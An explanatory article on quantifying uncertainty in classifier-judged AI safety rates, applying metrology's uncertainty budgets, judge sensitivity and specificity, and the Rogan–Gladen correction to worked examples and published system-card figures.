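# Uncertainty budgets for classifier-scored safety rates in model evaluations

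## How a safety rate is produced and where errors enter

A safety rate is the percentage of an AI model's responses that are harmful, or harmless, on a chosen set of test prompts. Developers publish these rates when they release a model. For example, Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, the safety report that accompanied the model's release, gave a "harmless response rate" of 94.67%, plus or minus 0.73 points. The test consisted of single requests that were harmful or clearly broke the company's usage policy. Having people review every response in such a test is slow and expensive, so evaluators usually use another model, called the judge, to decide which responses are harmful, and then calculate the rate from its verdicts.

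A count of this kind can be wrong for several unrelated reasons. Metrologists, who study measurement, handle this with an uncertainty budget, a table with a row for each source of error. Each row gives the error's size, how the measurer evaluated it and how much it contributes to the total uncertainty. The rows for a safety rate follow from how an evaluator produces the rate.

In the hypothetical test used here, an evaluator sends 1,000 prompts to a model and collects one response to each. The judge flags 40 of the responses as unsafe.

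### From prompt to percentage

The evaluator first draws a set of prompts, which may be written by hand, generated from templates, or taken from real traffic. A different set would have produced a different count. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats test questions as random draws from a much larger, unseen population of questions, which makes sampling the first source of error. This treatment also assumes that the population behind the prompts is the one the reader cares about, and no formula checks that. For example, a set of blunt requests for weapon instructions is weak evidence about how a model responds to a friendly user who reveals the same aim over ten turns.

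The prompt then goes to the system under test, the model whose safety is being measured. A language model builds its answer piece by piece, picking each piece at random according to probabilities it has computed, and a setting called temperature controls how much chance enters. The same prompt can therefore produce a refusal on one run and a partial recipe on the next. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, says that outputs still differ at a temperature of zero, for instance because providers process requests in batches. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce the variation, because that changes the model's behaviour. A model that complies with some request one time in ten may look perfectly safe when it gives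 only its most likely answer.

The system under test also includes the system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of a conversation), not just the trained weights. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 once through its programming interface with no system prompt and once with the system prompt that its consumer app uses. The harmless rate was 94.67% without the prompt and 99.53% with it, so the share of harmful responses differed by a factor of about eleven. Each rate is correct for its own setup, and the error enters when a reader takes one for the other. This is why metrologists insist on fixing the measurand, the exact quantity that a measurement aims to determine.

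Next, the judge scores the response against a rubric, the written policy or instructions that a judge or human annotator follows. Several kinds of error can enter at this step, and they are easy to confuse. The judge can misapply the rubric, missing a harmful answer or flagging a harmless one. It can give a different verdict when it scores the same text again. Another judge, or the same judge with a reworded rubric, may apply a different threshold for harm. And the people whose labels serve as the reference do not always agree on what is harmful.

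Anthropic's results show how much the line between passing and failing responses matters. The company describes its grading as "deliberately conservative" and reports that many of the flagged Fable 5.1 responses about illegal drugs actively discouraged drug use. The evaluation flagged them for their procedural detail. A judge with a more lenient rubric would pass some of these responses without making a mistake.

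Last, the evaluator averages the verdicts, and the result depends on what is counted. Red-teamers, who attack a model to get around its defences, report an attack success rate, which is the share of attacks that drew out a response the judge labelled harmful. Some count every attempt separately, while others count a request as a success if any one of, say, ten attempts works. Under the second rule, each extra attempt adds another chance of a false positive. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of safe responses, and its mistakes are independent, then ten attempts per request will produce a "success" on about 18% of requests even if the model never answers harmfully. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of judges under adversarial attack, treats this accumulation of false positives as a form of "judge-hacking".

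### The judge's errors

In the running example, the flagged rate, the share of responses that the judge labels unsafe, is 40 out of 1,000, or 4.0%. The unsafe rate is the share of responses that are unsafe according to the chosen reference labels, usually those of human annotators. The harmlessness rate is one minus the unsafe rate. Flagged and unsafe rates are easy to confuse. For example, Anthropic defines its harmless response rate as the share of prompts on which the response "did not facilitate the requested harm", but the number comes from verdicts about the responses.

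To measure the difference between the two rates, an evaluator needs a calibration set, which is a set of responses labelled by both people and the judge. The International Network's guidance recommends such a check on a representative sample. The guidance mainly covers capability tests and excludes red-teaming, but the grading step is the same. Suppose people had labelled all 1,000 responses in the example and found 25 unsafe.

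| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe by reference labels | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| Safe by reference labels | 20 | 955 | 975 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the probability that the judge flags a response that is unsafe by the reference labels, here 20 out of 25, or 80%. Specificity is the probability that it passes a response that is safe by those labels, here 955 out of 975, or 97.9%. The false positive rate is one minus the specificity, or 2.1%. Youden's J combines the two into a single score, sensitivity plus specificity minus one, here 0.78. A perfect judge has a J of 1, and a judge whose verdicts carry no information has a J of 0. For example, a judge that passes every response has a specificity of 100% but a sensitivity of 0%, so its J is 0, and it would rate every model harmless.

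The judge in the table agrees with the human labels on 975 of 1,000 responses, but half of its flags are wrong, and its flagged rate of 4.0% is well above the unsafe rate of 2.5%. Safe responses outnumber unsafe ones by 39 to one, so even with a small false positive rate and fairly high sensitivity, the judge produces as many false flags as correct ones. Without the human labels, the evaluator would see only the bottom row of the table.

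Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the pattern is general. If a judge makes both kinds of mistake, the raw share of positive verdicts tends to be too high when the true share is low and too low when the true share is high. (A positive verdict means "correct" in their paper and "unsafe" here.) Safety tests on recent models mostly fall at the low end, where false alarms dominate. An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can correct for them, but the correction adds uncertainty.

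### The standard error and the usual interval

The standard error of a rate is the standard deviation the rate would have if the evaluator repeated the test many times with fresh draws. For a proportion p from n independent verdicts, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.04 and n = 1,000, the standard error is 0.0062, or 0.62 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the rate, here from about 2.8% to 5.2%. The 95% describes the method, because about 95% of intervals built this way from repeated tests should contain the true value. The share that actually contain it is called the coverage.

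The formula is an approximation that works poorly near 0% and 100%, where safety rates tend to fall. On 300 election-related prompts, Anthropic reported a harmless rate of 99.67%, plus or minus 0.66 points. The formula gives almost exactly that margin for 299 harmless verdicts out of 300, and the resulting interval extends above 100%. If all 300 verdicts were harmless, the formula would give a margin of zero. *CogniLoad* (2025), a reasoning benchmark, uses the Wilson interval for its error bars. This interval avoids both faults by moving the centre slightly towards 50% and allowing different margins above and below the measured rate. It runs from 98.1% to 99.9% for 299 harmless verdicts and from 98.7% to 100% for 300. For the running example, it runs from 3.0% to 5.4%, close enough to the usual interval that the choice hardly matters.

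The interval from 2.8% to 5.2% covers the randomness of the responses as well as the choice of prompts. Miller splits the variance of a score into a part from the choice of questions and a part from the randomness of the answer to a given question. With one response per prompt, the spread of the verdicts includes both parts, along with any randomness in the judge's scoring of that response. A budget that added a row for the randomness of generation to the 0.62 points would count that randomness twice.

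The quantity being estimated is the rate at which this judge, using this rubric, would flag this system's responses across the whole population of similar prompts. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes performance across such a population from performance on the fixed questions in the test. *New Report*, a summary of that work by the US standards institute NIST, explains that for a reader who cares only about the fixed set, the sampling of prompts is not a source of error and the usual interval is too wide.

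The interval can also understate sampling error, because the formula assumes that prompts are independent. A safety set that translates one request into seven languages, or fills one template with fifty topics, contains fewer independent observations than prompts. When Miller accounted for such grouping, the standard error roughly tripled on a reading-comprehension test with many questions per passage and nearly doubled on a mathematics test that repeats each question across languages.

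Even with independent prompts, the interval is valid only for the flagged rate, not the unsafe rate. In the table above, the unsafe rate is 2.5%, below the interval's lower end. The interval also does not account for the choice of judge and rubric wording, disagreement among annotators, or any mismatch between the test prompts and real use.

### Scatter and shift

Errors that vary independently from one response to the next partly cancel in an average. Quadrupling the number of prompts halves the standard error, and going from 1,000 to 10,000 prompts would reduce it from 0.62 to 0.20 points. More prompts don't reduce an error that pushes the verdicts in one direction. The judge in the table raises 20 false alarms and misses 5 harmful responses, which raises the measured rate by 1.5 points, and this shift would be the same with 10,000 prompts. The confidence interval would narrow to between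 3.6% and 4.4%, leaving it further from the true rate of 2.5%.

In simulations, Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that intervals that ignore the choice of prompt wording, judge and temperature contain the true value less often as the number of test items grows. On a set of real safety verdicts, the usual standard error was 43% too small, and nominal 95% intervals had 80% coverage, compared with 93% for intervals that accounted for these choices. Messing had no human reference labels for the safety items, so any bias shared by all the judges would add further error.

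Whether an error is random or systematic depends partly on the test's design. If an evaluator uses a single judge, that judge's strictness affects every verdict. If the evaluator uses five different judges, their biases differ and partly average out, but the sample size for that source of error is five, however many prompts there are.

A shift caused by strict grading matters less when comparing two models, because it lowers both models' rates. But it lowers them by similar amounts only if both models produce borderline responses about equally often. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1's harmless rate was 1.67 points below that of Claude Opus 5. Anthropic attributes most of the gap to illegal substances, where its conservative grading flagged responses that discouraged drug use. Some of the gap may therefore come from the rubric, but it is impossible to tell how much from the two rates alone.

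Evidence about these errors comes from different kinds of work. Measurement standards provide rules for listing and combining uncertainty components, including those not estimated from repeated observations. Mathematical formulas relate a judge's sensitivity and specificity to a corrected rate and its uncertainty. The sizes of the errors have to be found by experiment. Audits compare judges with human labels, repeated runs isolate the effects of generation and prompt wording, crossed experiments vary judges and rubrics together, and annotation studies measure how much people disagree over the labels. Published safety reports show which components developers count in practice.

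## What measurement standards require

In the 1970s, national measurement laboratories had no agreed way to state how uncertain a result was. The International Committee for Weights and Measures, the highest authority in metrology, took up the problem in 1977, and its bureau sent a questionnaire to 32 laboratories. Almost all of the 21 that replied wanted a common procedure, but they did not agree on which one. In 1980, experts from 11 laboratories agreed on a short text, Recommendation INC-1, which became the basis of the Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement (GUM). The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which represents eight international organisations, now maintains the GUM. Its core document is JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), a lightly corrected version of the 1995 edition.

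Under INC-1, a detailed report of uncertainty includes a list, called the uncertainty budget, of every component and the method used to obtain its value. Components are Type A if a laboratory evaluates them statistically and Type B if it evaluates them in any other way. Laboratories previously classified uncertainties as random or systematic, but INC-1 advises against the term "systematic uncertainty" as misleading.

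The same error can change from random to systematic. Suppose an evaluator checks a judge against human labels on 1,000 responses and, by chance, measures a false positive rate slightly above the true one. This error is random. If the evaluator then uses the measured rate to correct every later test, the same error shifts all of those results in the same direction.

### The measurand, the model and the corrections

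The first step is to specify the measurand in enough detail that it has a single value at the accuracy required. JCGM gives the example of a steel bar about a metre long. A laboratory must specify the temperature and pressure if it states the bar's length to the nearest micrometre, but not if it states the length to the nearest millimetre. For a safety rate, the specification would name the system under test, the population of prompts and the procedure for deciding which responses are unsafe. If that procedure leaves room for disagreement, the incomplete definition is a source of uncertainty.

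Next comes the measurement model, an equation that gives the result as a function of its inputs: Y = f(X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ). It should contain every quantity that adds significantly to the uncertainty, including corrections. In the running example, the judge flagged 40 of 1,000 responses. Suppose the evaluator also has a separate calibration set of 1,000 responses, on which the judge raised 20 false alarms and missed 5 unsafe responses. (These figures, like all those in the example, are illustrative.) A simple model is:

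unsafe rate = flagged rate − net false flags

The net false flags are the false alarms minus the misses, as a share of all responses. Here they are 15 in 1,000, or 1.5%, so the estimated unsafe rate is 4.0% − 1.5% = 2.5%. The measurement model assumes that the judge's net error is the same in the test as in the calibration set.

Subtracting the 1.5 points follows the GUM's rule to correct for known systematic effects that are significant. For example, connecting a voltmeter to a circuit slightly changes the voltage being measured. The laboratory calculates the change, corrects for it, and includes the correction's uncertainty in the budget. JCGM advises against leaving the result uncorrected and widening the error bar instead, so an evaluator who knows that the judge overstates the rate by 1.5 points should not publish 4.0% with a generous margin. A budget can't include an effect that nobody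 has noticed, so even a result with a careful budget can be wrong.

### Type A and Type B evaluation

Each input needs a standard uncertainty, which is its uncertainty expressed as a standard deviation. Both inputs in the model above come from repeated observations, so the evaluation is Type A. The standard uncertainty of the flagged rate is the standard error found earlier, 0.62 points. For the net false flags, each calibration response counts as +1 if it is a false alarm, −1 if it is a miss and 0 otherwise. The standard uncertainty is the standard deviation of these values divided by the square root of 1,000, which is 0.50 points.

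A Type B evaluation uses whatever else the laboratory knows, such as earlier data, a manufacturer's specification, a calibration certificate or a handbook. Often the only information is a pair of limits. In one of JCGM's examples, a handbook gives the thermal expansion coefficient of copper as 16.52 millionths per degree, with an error that should not exceed 0.40 millionths. The laboratory has no reason to favour any value between the limits, so it treats them all as equally likely. The standard deviation of this distribution is its half-width divided by √3, so the standard uncertainty is 0.40/√3 = 0.23 millionths per degree.

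An evaluator can also convert a bounded guess into a standard uncertainty. Suppose the calibration responses came from an older model, the evaluator has no human labels for the new one, and they judge that the 1.5-point correction could be off by at most 1 point in either direction. If all values in that range are equally likely, the standard uncertainty is 1/√3, or 0.58 points. If values near the middle are more plausible than values near the limits, a triangular distribution may be better, which gives 1/√6, or 0.41 points. Neither calculation makes the limits more reliable. JCGM recommends gathering more data when a component of this kind contributes significantly to the total uncertainty.

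A Type B evaluation can be as reliable as a standard deviation calculated from a few observations, because that standard deviation is itself uncertain. By JCGM's approximation, the relative uncertainty of a standard deviation is 10% with 50 observations and 24% with 10. The same formula gives about 35% with 5. So if an evaluator estimates the effect of choosing a different judge by trying five judges, the resulting row in the budget is not necessarily more reliable than a well-informed guess.

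### Combining the components

Two rods laid end to end have lengths with standard uncertainties of 3 mm and 4 mm. If their errors are independent, the total length has a standard uncertainty of √(3² + 4²) = 5 mm.

The general rule, which JCGM calls the law of propagation of uncertainty, adds a weight for each input and a term for each pair of inputs whose errors are related:

u²(y) = Σ cᵢ² u²(xᵢ) + 2 Σ cᵢ cⱼ u(xᵢ, xⱼ)

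Here u(y) is the combined standard uncertainty of the result, and u(xᵢ) is the standard uncertainty of input i. The weight cᵢ is the partial derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ, which is how much the result changes per unit change in that input. The second sum runs over all pairs of different inputs, and u(xᵢ, xⱼ) is their covariance, which is positive if their errors tend to have the same sign.

With independent inputs, a small budget for the example looks like this:

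| Component | Evaluation | Standard uncertainty (points) | Weight | Contribution to variance (points²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged rate | Type A, 1,000 test responses | 0.62 | +1 | 0.384 |
| Net false flags | Type A, 1,000 calibration responses | 0.50 | −1 | 0.248 |
| Use of an older model's calibration | Type B, limits of ±1 point | 0.58 | −1 | 0.333 |
| Combined | | 0.98 | | 0.965 |

The combined uncertainty is 0.98 points, more than 1.5 times the 0.62 points that the usual formula gives for the flagged rate alone. Because the components add as squares, small ones have little effect on the total. Eliminating the calibration set's sampling error would reduce the total only to 0.85 points.

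Covariance can change the total uncertainty considerably. Suppose people had labelled the 1,000 test responses, so the same responses supplied both the flagged rate and the net false flags. A false alarm would then raise both inputs, which have a covariance of 0.194. The errors partly cancel because the inputs' weights have opposite signs. Including the covariance term reduces the combined uncertainty of the first two rows from 0.79 points to √(0.384 + 0.248 − 0.388) = 0.49 points. This equals the standard error of a direct count of 25 unsafe responses in 1,000, because the judge's verdicts add no information when every response has a human label.

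In other cases, ignoring covariance makes the uncertainty too small. JCGM describes ten resistors wired in series, all calibrated against the same standard resistor, which has a standard uncertainty of 0.1 ohms. Treating the ten errors as independent gives an uncertainty of 0.32 ohms for the total resistance. The correct figure is 1 ohm, because any error in the standard affects all ten resistors equally. Similarly, an evaluator who averages ten test sets scored by one judge will understate the uncertainty if they treat the judge's errors as independent across the sets.

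### The coverage factor

When readers need an interval, the laboratory multiplies the combined standard uncertainty by a coverage factor, k, to get the expanded uncertainty. If the result is roughly normally distributed and its spread is estimated from enough data, k = 2 gives about 95% coverage and k = 3 about 99%. In the example, k = 2 gives 2.5% ± 2.0 percentage points. JCGM avoids calling this a confidence interval, which statisticians reserve for cases where every uncertainty component comes from a Type A evaluation. Here one-third of the variance comes from a guess, so the 95% coverage figure depends partly on the evaluator's judgement.

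The report should always state the coverage factor k, because readers need it to convert the interval back into a standard uncertainty for use in other calculations. For example, Anthropic gave ±0.73 points for Fable 5.1. The standard uncertainty is 0.37 points if that is a 95% interval, and 0.73 points if it is one standard error.

### When Monte Carlo replaces the formula

The propagation formula is a linear approximation, which assumes that the result changes in proportion to each input across that input's plausible range. The subtraction model above meets this condition exactly, but some corrections for judge errors do not, because they divide by Youden's J. In the example, J is 0.78, with a standard uncertainty of about 0.08, because only 25 of the calibration responses are unsafe. If the true J is two standard uncertainties higher, 1/J falls by 0.22, but if it is two lower, 1/J rises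 by 0.33. The linear formula gives 0.26 in both directions, so it understates how far 1/J could rise.

The alternative is Monte Carlo propagation. A program draws a value for each input from that input's probability distribution, drawing related inputs jointly, and calculates the result. It repeats this many times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval, which need not be symmetric. JCGM's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023), a new introduction to the GUM, treats the Monte Carlo result as the benchmark for checking the formula. If the two agree to the accuracy needed, the laboratory can keep the formula. Otherwise, it should consider another method, such as Monte Carlo itself. Because Monte Carlo uses the same inputs as the formula, it can't correct a bad guess about their limits.

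### A verdict has no magnitude

The GUM is mainly about well-defined physical quantities. Its companion, metrology's international vocabulary, would class a verdict of "unsafe" not as a quantity but as a nominal property, which has no magnitude, like the colour of a paint sample or a country code. *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models* (Bilson, Cox and colleagues, 2025) explains that the current vocabulary restricts the word "measurement" to quantities and uses "examination" for nominal properties. Metrologists disagree about this. Some publications from NIST and from New Zealand's standards laboratory use "measurement" for both, and the committee preparing the vocabulary's next edition is discussing a chapter on nominal properties.

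Defining "unsafe" as a degree of harm above some limit does not avoid the problem. The GUM covers tests against a limit, such as whether the mercury in a water sample exceeds a permitted concentration, but those tests start from a quantity with a unit and a limit fixed in advance. Harm has no unit, and a judge's threshold depends on its rubric and training. Bilson and colleagues point out that when researchers choose a threshold empirically, as some do to detect clouds in satellite images, the choice adds an uncertainty that the GUM's method for such tests leaves out.

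Bilson and colleagues propose that classifiers report a probability for every possible class instead of a single verdict. For a nominal property, these probabilities serve the same purpose as a probability distribution over values does for a quantity. They are harder to reduce to one number, because classes have no distance between them and so no standard deviation. The paper compares seven statistics for doing so, each scaled from 0 for certainty to 1 for maximum doubt. For a classifier that gives 75% to one class and 25% to the other, the seven range from 0.33 to 0.81. Bilson and colleagues therefore recommend carrying the full set of probabilities into later calculations.

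In a count of unsafe responses, each response adds 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so it contributes p to the expected count and p(1 − p) to the variance. If the judge returns only verdicts, the evaluator can get the probabilities from the calibration set by Bayes' theorem. *Quantifying uncertainty in qualitative analysis*, a paper on chemical identification, favours the theorem as a framework for such tests. In the example, half of the 40 flagged responses are unsafe, and so are 5 of the 960 that the judge passed, or 0.52%. The expected count is 40 × 0.5 + 960 × 0.0052, or 25. If the doubts about different responses are independent, the variance is about 15 and the standard uncertainty is 3.9 responses, or 0.39 percentage points. This covers only the doubt about how people would label these particular responses. The uncertainty from sampling prompts and the uncertainty of the probabilities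 themselves must be added.

The accuracy of the probabilities also depends on how closely the calibration data match the new data. Bilson and colleagues tested their approach on a classifier that identifies land cover from satellite images of a part of Scotland, trained on pixels from 2020. It misclassified 1.2% of the other pixels from that year, but 5.7% of pixels from 2021. Its stated probabilities were appropriately less certain for 2021, but also less accurate. One measure of the error in these probabilities rose from 0.08 to 0.57, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than knowing only how common each class is. A judge calibrated on one model's responses may deteriorate in the same way on the next model's, so the small budget above includes a row for this.

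### How many tests a low error rate demands

Analytical chemists have long had to report yes-or-no results, such as whether a sample contains a banned drug or whether fire debris contains an accelerant. In 2021 Eurachem, a European network of chemistry organisations, and its global counterpart CITAC published a guide to the reliability of such tests, *Assessment of performance and uncertainty in qualitative chemical analysis*. It focuses on false response rates, meaning the false positive rate and the false negative rate (one minus the sensitivity). Under earlier draft guidance from Eurachem's working group, a laboratory should assess at least the more important of the two rates, and preferably both.

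Which rate matters more depends on how the test is used. A blood bank will accept many false alarms to avoid passing on an infection, whereas a hospital laboratory can retest a patient. This comparison comes from a review of the guide for medical laboratories, *Eurachem/CITAC Guide "Assessment of Performance and Uncertainty in Qualitative Chemical Analysis"* (2022), which also explains that the guide puts a 95% Wilson interval around the sensitivity and the specificity. In one of the review's examples, a hepatitis C test detects all 20 infected samples and raises one false alarm on 80 healthy ones. The lower limits are 93% for specificity and 84% for sensitivity, so the results are still compatible with a test that misses about one infection in six.

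Establishing a lower error rate takes far more tests. If a judge makes no mistakes on n safe responses, the upper Wilson limit on its false positive rate is 3.84/(n + 3.84). Lowering this limit to 1% takes about 380 error-free responses, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,840. Estimating a low rate takes more tests than ruling out a higher one. To estimate a rate of 0.1% with a relative standard uncertainty of 20%, an evaluator would need about 25 errors, and so about 25,000 labelled safe responses. According to a summary of the guide, *Eurachem/CITAC guide on assessing the performance and uncertainty in qualitative chemical analysis*, the number of tests needed can be unfeasible for highly selective methods. Chemists can sometimes simulate an instrument's signal instead, but evaluators have no comparable physical model of how a language model reaches a verdict.

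A safety judge's sensitivity is usually harder to estimate than its specificity, because unsafe responses are scarce. The judge in the example caught 20 of 25 unsafe responses, and the Wilson interval for its sensitivity runs from 61% to 91%. To find 100 unsafe responses at the same frequency, people would have to label about 4,000 randomly chosen responses.

The chemistry guide makes no recommendation on whether laboratories should routinely report the uncertainty of yes-or-no results. Eurachem notes that ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for accrediting testing laboratories, doesn't require it either. The requirements are therefore looser for a single verdict than for a measured number. But a safety rate is a number, so the stricter requirements could apply if it meets the conditions for a measurement.

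### Measuring without a standard for harm

The main objection to an uncertainty budget for an unsafe rate is that harm has no reference standard. When a shop weighs fruit, a chain of calibrations, each with a stated uncertainty, connects its scale to the definition of the kilogram. Metrologists call this traceability. JCGM's 2023 introduction takes a broad view of measurement that includes computational processes and virtual objects, so a test of software can qualify. But it still requires a comparison with a measurement standard somewhere in the process, so that the result is traceable to a unit. No institute keeps a reference sample of harm, so an evaluator has only people's labels, which depend on the policy and on who applies it. On this view, there is no true unsafe rate, and an uncertainty budget makes an opinion look more precise than it is.

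One reply is that a rate, unlike a single verdict, is not nominal. The share of responses from a stated population that a named procedure would label unsafe is one count divided by another. If the procedure is fixed, that share has a definite value, and the methods above apply to it. JCGM already accepts values expressed by reference to a measurement procedure when no unit is available. Rockwell hardness, for instance, is defined by the test that produces it. Even the land-cover study had no independent truth to compare with. Its reference labels came from earlier maps, and the researchers kept only pixels to which an earlier classifier had assigned a class with more than 95% probability.

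This reply is enough to justify a budget, but accepting it means giving up traceability. In an example from JCGM, a laboratory could calibrate a voltage standard against an internationally agreed reference value with a relative uncertainty of 2 parts in 100 million. The uncertainty was 20 times larger when the result was expressed in volts, because the agreed value was itself uncertain in terms of the volt. The smaller figure is legitimate because it describes a different measurand, the ratio of the voltage to the agreed reference. Similarly, the budget for a safety rate relative to a named labelling procedure leaves out any doubt about whether the procedure identifies harm correctly. Metrologists could calculate the missing part for the volt and add it back, but nobody can do this for harm because there is no wider standard to compare the procedure with.

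Two developers who each report an unsafe rate of 2.5% under their own policies have not shown that their models are equally safe, however complete their uncertainty budgets. ISO 33406, a 2024 standard for reference materials with qualitative properties, offers a partial remedy. As Bilson and colleagues describe it, a producer who assigns a nominal property by comparison with reference data should state which reference it used. For a safety rate, that would mean publishing the labelling policy, who the annotators were, how many labelled each response and how the evaluator settled disagreements. If several developers also ran their judges on one shared set of labelled responses, they could compare their results, but only relative to that set's labels.

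## The mathematics of correcting for judge errors

The subtraction model fails if the test and calibration sets contain different proportions of unsafe responses, because a judge can miss harm only in unsafe responses and raise false alarms only on safe ones. Epidemiologists face the same problem when they estimate a disease's prevalence from an imperfect screening test. In 1978 Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction that treats the two kinds of error separately. It requires only that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in calibration and test, which may not hold if the responses come from different models. The calculations below assume that both rates are the same and that the human labels are correct.

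### From the flagged rate to the unsafe rate

Let θ be the unsafe rate, S the judge's sensitivity and F its false positive rate. The judge flags a share S of the unsafe responses and a share F of the safe ones, so the flagged rate p is:

p = Sθ + F(1 − θ) = (S − F)θ + F

F is one minus the specificity, so S − F is Youden's J:

flagged rate = J × unsafe rate + false positive rate

A model that never responds harmfully still has a flagged rate of F, and each extra point of real harm raises the flagged rate by only J points. Solving for the unsafe rate gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

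θ = (p − F) / J

The calibration set used so far had only 25 unsafe responses. Suppose the evaluator replaces it with a set that deliberately includes many more, and the judge flags 170 of its 200 unsafe responses and 8 of its 400 safe ones. (These figures are again illustrative.) The sensitivity is 85%, the false positive rate is 2% and J is 0.83. For the 40 flags in 1,000 test responses, the corrected unsafe rate is (0.04 − 0.02)/0.83, or 2.4%. This means that about half of the 40 flags are false alarms, and that the judge missed three or four unsafe responses.

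Lee and colleagues brought this correction to language-model judges. Their positive class is "correct" where a safety test has "unsafe", so their symbols translate as follows:

| Symbol in Lee and colleagues | Their meaning | Meaning here | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ | true accuracy | unsafe rate | 2.4% (estimated) |
| p̂ | share judged correct | flagged rate, p | 4.0% |
| q₁ | probability of passing a correct answer | sensitivity, S | 85% |
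| q₀ | probability of rejecting an incorrect answer | specificity, 1 − F | 98% |
| n | test answers | test responses | 1,000 |
| m₁ | correct answers in the calibration set | unsafe calibration responses | 200 |
| m₀ | incorrect answers in the calibration set | safe calibration responses | 400 |

Matching "correct" with "safe" instead also works, but mixing the two conventions gives a wrong answer. Under the "safe" convention, the two error rates swap, so q₁ becomes the specificity and q₀ the sensitivity, and the formula returns the harmlessness rate of 97.6%.

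### The uncertainty of the corrected rate

The corrected rate has three inputs, p, S and F, each estimated from a separate group of responses, so their errors are independent. The law of propagation needs a weight for each input, which is the derivative of (p − F)/(S − F). The weights are 1/J for the flagged rate, −(1 − θ)/J for the false positive rate and −θ/J for the sensitivity. Multiplying the variance of each input by its squared weight gives the three-term variance that Lee and colleagues use:

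Var(θ) = [ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² F(1 − F)/m₀ + θ² S(1 − S)/m₁ ] / J²

For the running example:

| Component | Standard uncertainty (points) | Weight | Contribution to variance (points²) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged rate, 1,000 test responses | 0.62 | 1.20 | 0.557 | 45% |
| False positive rate, 400 safe responses | 0.70 | −1.18 | 0.677 | 55% |
| Sensitivity, 200 unsafe responses | 2.52 | −0.03 | 0.005 | 0.4% |
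| Combined | 1.11 | | 1.240 | |

The corrected rate is therefore 2.4% with a standard uncertainty of 1.1 points, compared with 0.62 points for the flagged rate. With a coverage factor of 2, the interval runs from 0.2% to 4.6%.

*Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*, a study of diagnostic tests, notes that Rogan and Gladen's interval, which has this simple form, is known to perform poorly because it relies on a normal approximation. Lee and colleagues use an adjusted version that adds a few imaginary successes and failures to each count before applying the formula, then shifts the centre slightly. For the example, the adjusted interval runs from 0.04% to 4.6%, so it barely excludes an unsafe rate of zero.

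They tested this interval by simulating a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, using 1,000 test answers and 200 calibration answers. They ran 10,000 repetitions at each of 21 true accuracies from 0% to 100%. The 95% interval contained the true accuracy close to 95% of the time at every accuracy tested. An interval around the raw score almost never contained it, except at a few accuracies where the judge's errors happened to cancel.

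Correction can still make an estimate worse. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) cites a 2003 veterinary epidemiology analysis that found the corrected rate can have a larger mean squared error than the raw one. In the example, the flagged rate is 1.6 points too high and has a standard error of 0.62 points, so its typical (root-mean-square) error is 1.7 points. The correction reduces this to 1.1 points. But if the evaluator had labelled only 100 safe responses, the corrected rate would have a standard uncertainty of 1.8 points, slightly more than the uncorrected rate's error of 1.7.

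### Why specificity matters most when harm is rare

Sensitivity is the least certain input in the table, but it contributes almost nothing to the total uncertainty. The correction subtracts the false positive rate F from the flagged rate, so an error in F shifts the corrected rate by almost the same amount. Sensitivity appears only in the divisor, which rescales a difference that is already small. An error in F has (1 − θ)/θ times the effect of an equal error in sensitivity, or about 40 times in the example.

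If the judge's true sensitivity were 75%, ten points lower than measured, the corrected rate would rise from 2.4% to 2.7%. If the false positive rate were 3%, one point higher than measured, the corrected rate would halve to 1.2%, and at 4% it would be zero.

The uncertainty in the false positive rate also limits how much adding prompts can reduce the standard uncertainty. Increasing the number of test responses from 1,000 to 10,000 reduces it only from 1.11 to 0.86 points, and with an unlimited number it is still 0.83. Labelling 1,200 more safe responses, for a total of 1,600, also reduces it to 0.86 with only 1,000 test responses.

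Lee and colleagues therefore recommend choosing how many calibration responses of each kind to label. If the judge is fairly accurate, the interval is shortest when:

m₀ / m₁ ≈ (1/p − 1) √(F / (1 − S))

Because F and S are unknown beforehand, the procedure estimates the ratio from a small pilot set, for example ten responses of each kind, and allocates the remaining labels accordingly. In the running example the ratio is about 8.8, so a budget of 600 labels would cover 539 safe and 61 unsafe responses, which reduces the standard uncertainty from 1.11 to 1.04 points. The formula approximates the unsafe rate with the flagged rate, which is rough when half of the flags are wrong. Minimising the three-term variance directly gives 36 unsafe responses, but this only lowers the uncertainty to 1.03 points.

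The saving is modest because the original split already included twice as many safe responses as unsafe ones. The procedure also needs a supply of responses whose labels people can guess in advance. Random sampling finds unsafe responses too slowly for this, so an evaluator would probably collect them from red-teaming or an older, less safe model. That makes the assumption of equal error rates harder to defend, particularly for sensitivity, because blatant harm is easier to catch than subtle harm.

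### When the judge is worth using

An evaluator who has a budget for 600 human labels could skip the judge and have people label 600 responses drawn at random. At an unsafe rate of 2.4%, they would find about 14 unsafe responses, and the standard uncertainty would be √(0.024 × 0.976/600), or about 0.63 points. Using the judge and the correction gives a larger uncertainty of 1.1 points, even though the judge scored 1,000 more responses, and no number of additional judged responses would reduce it to 0.63 points.

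Lee and colleagues derive the condition under which a judge helps. They compare two uses of the same number of human labels, one to count unsafe responses directly and the other to calibrate a judge that then scores an unlimited number of responses. With many labels, the judge gives the smaller variance if:

θ(1 − θ) ≥ [ (1 − θ) F(1 − F) + θ S(1 − S) ] / J²

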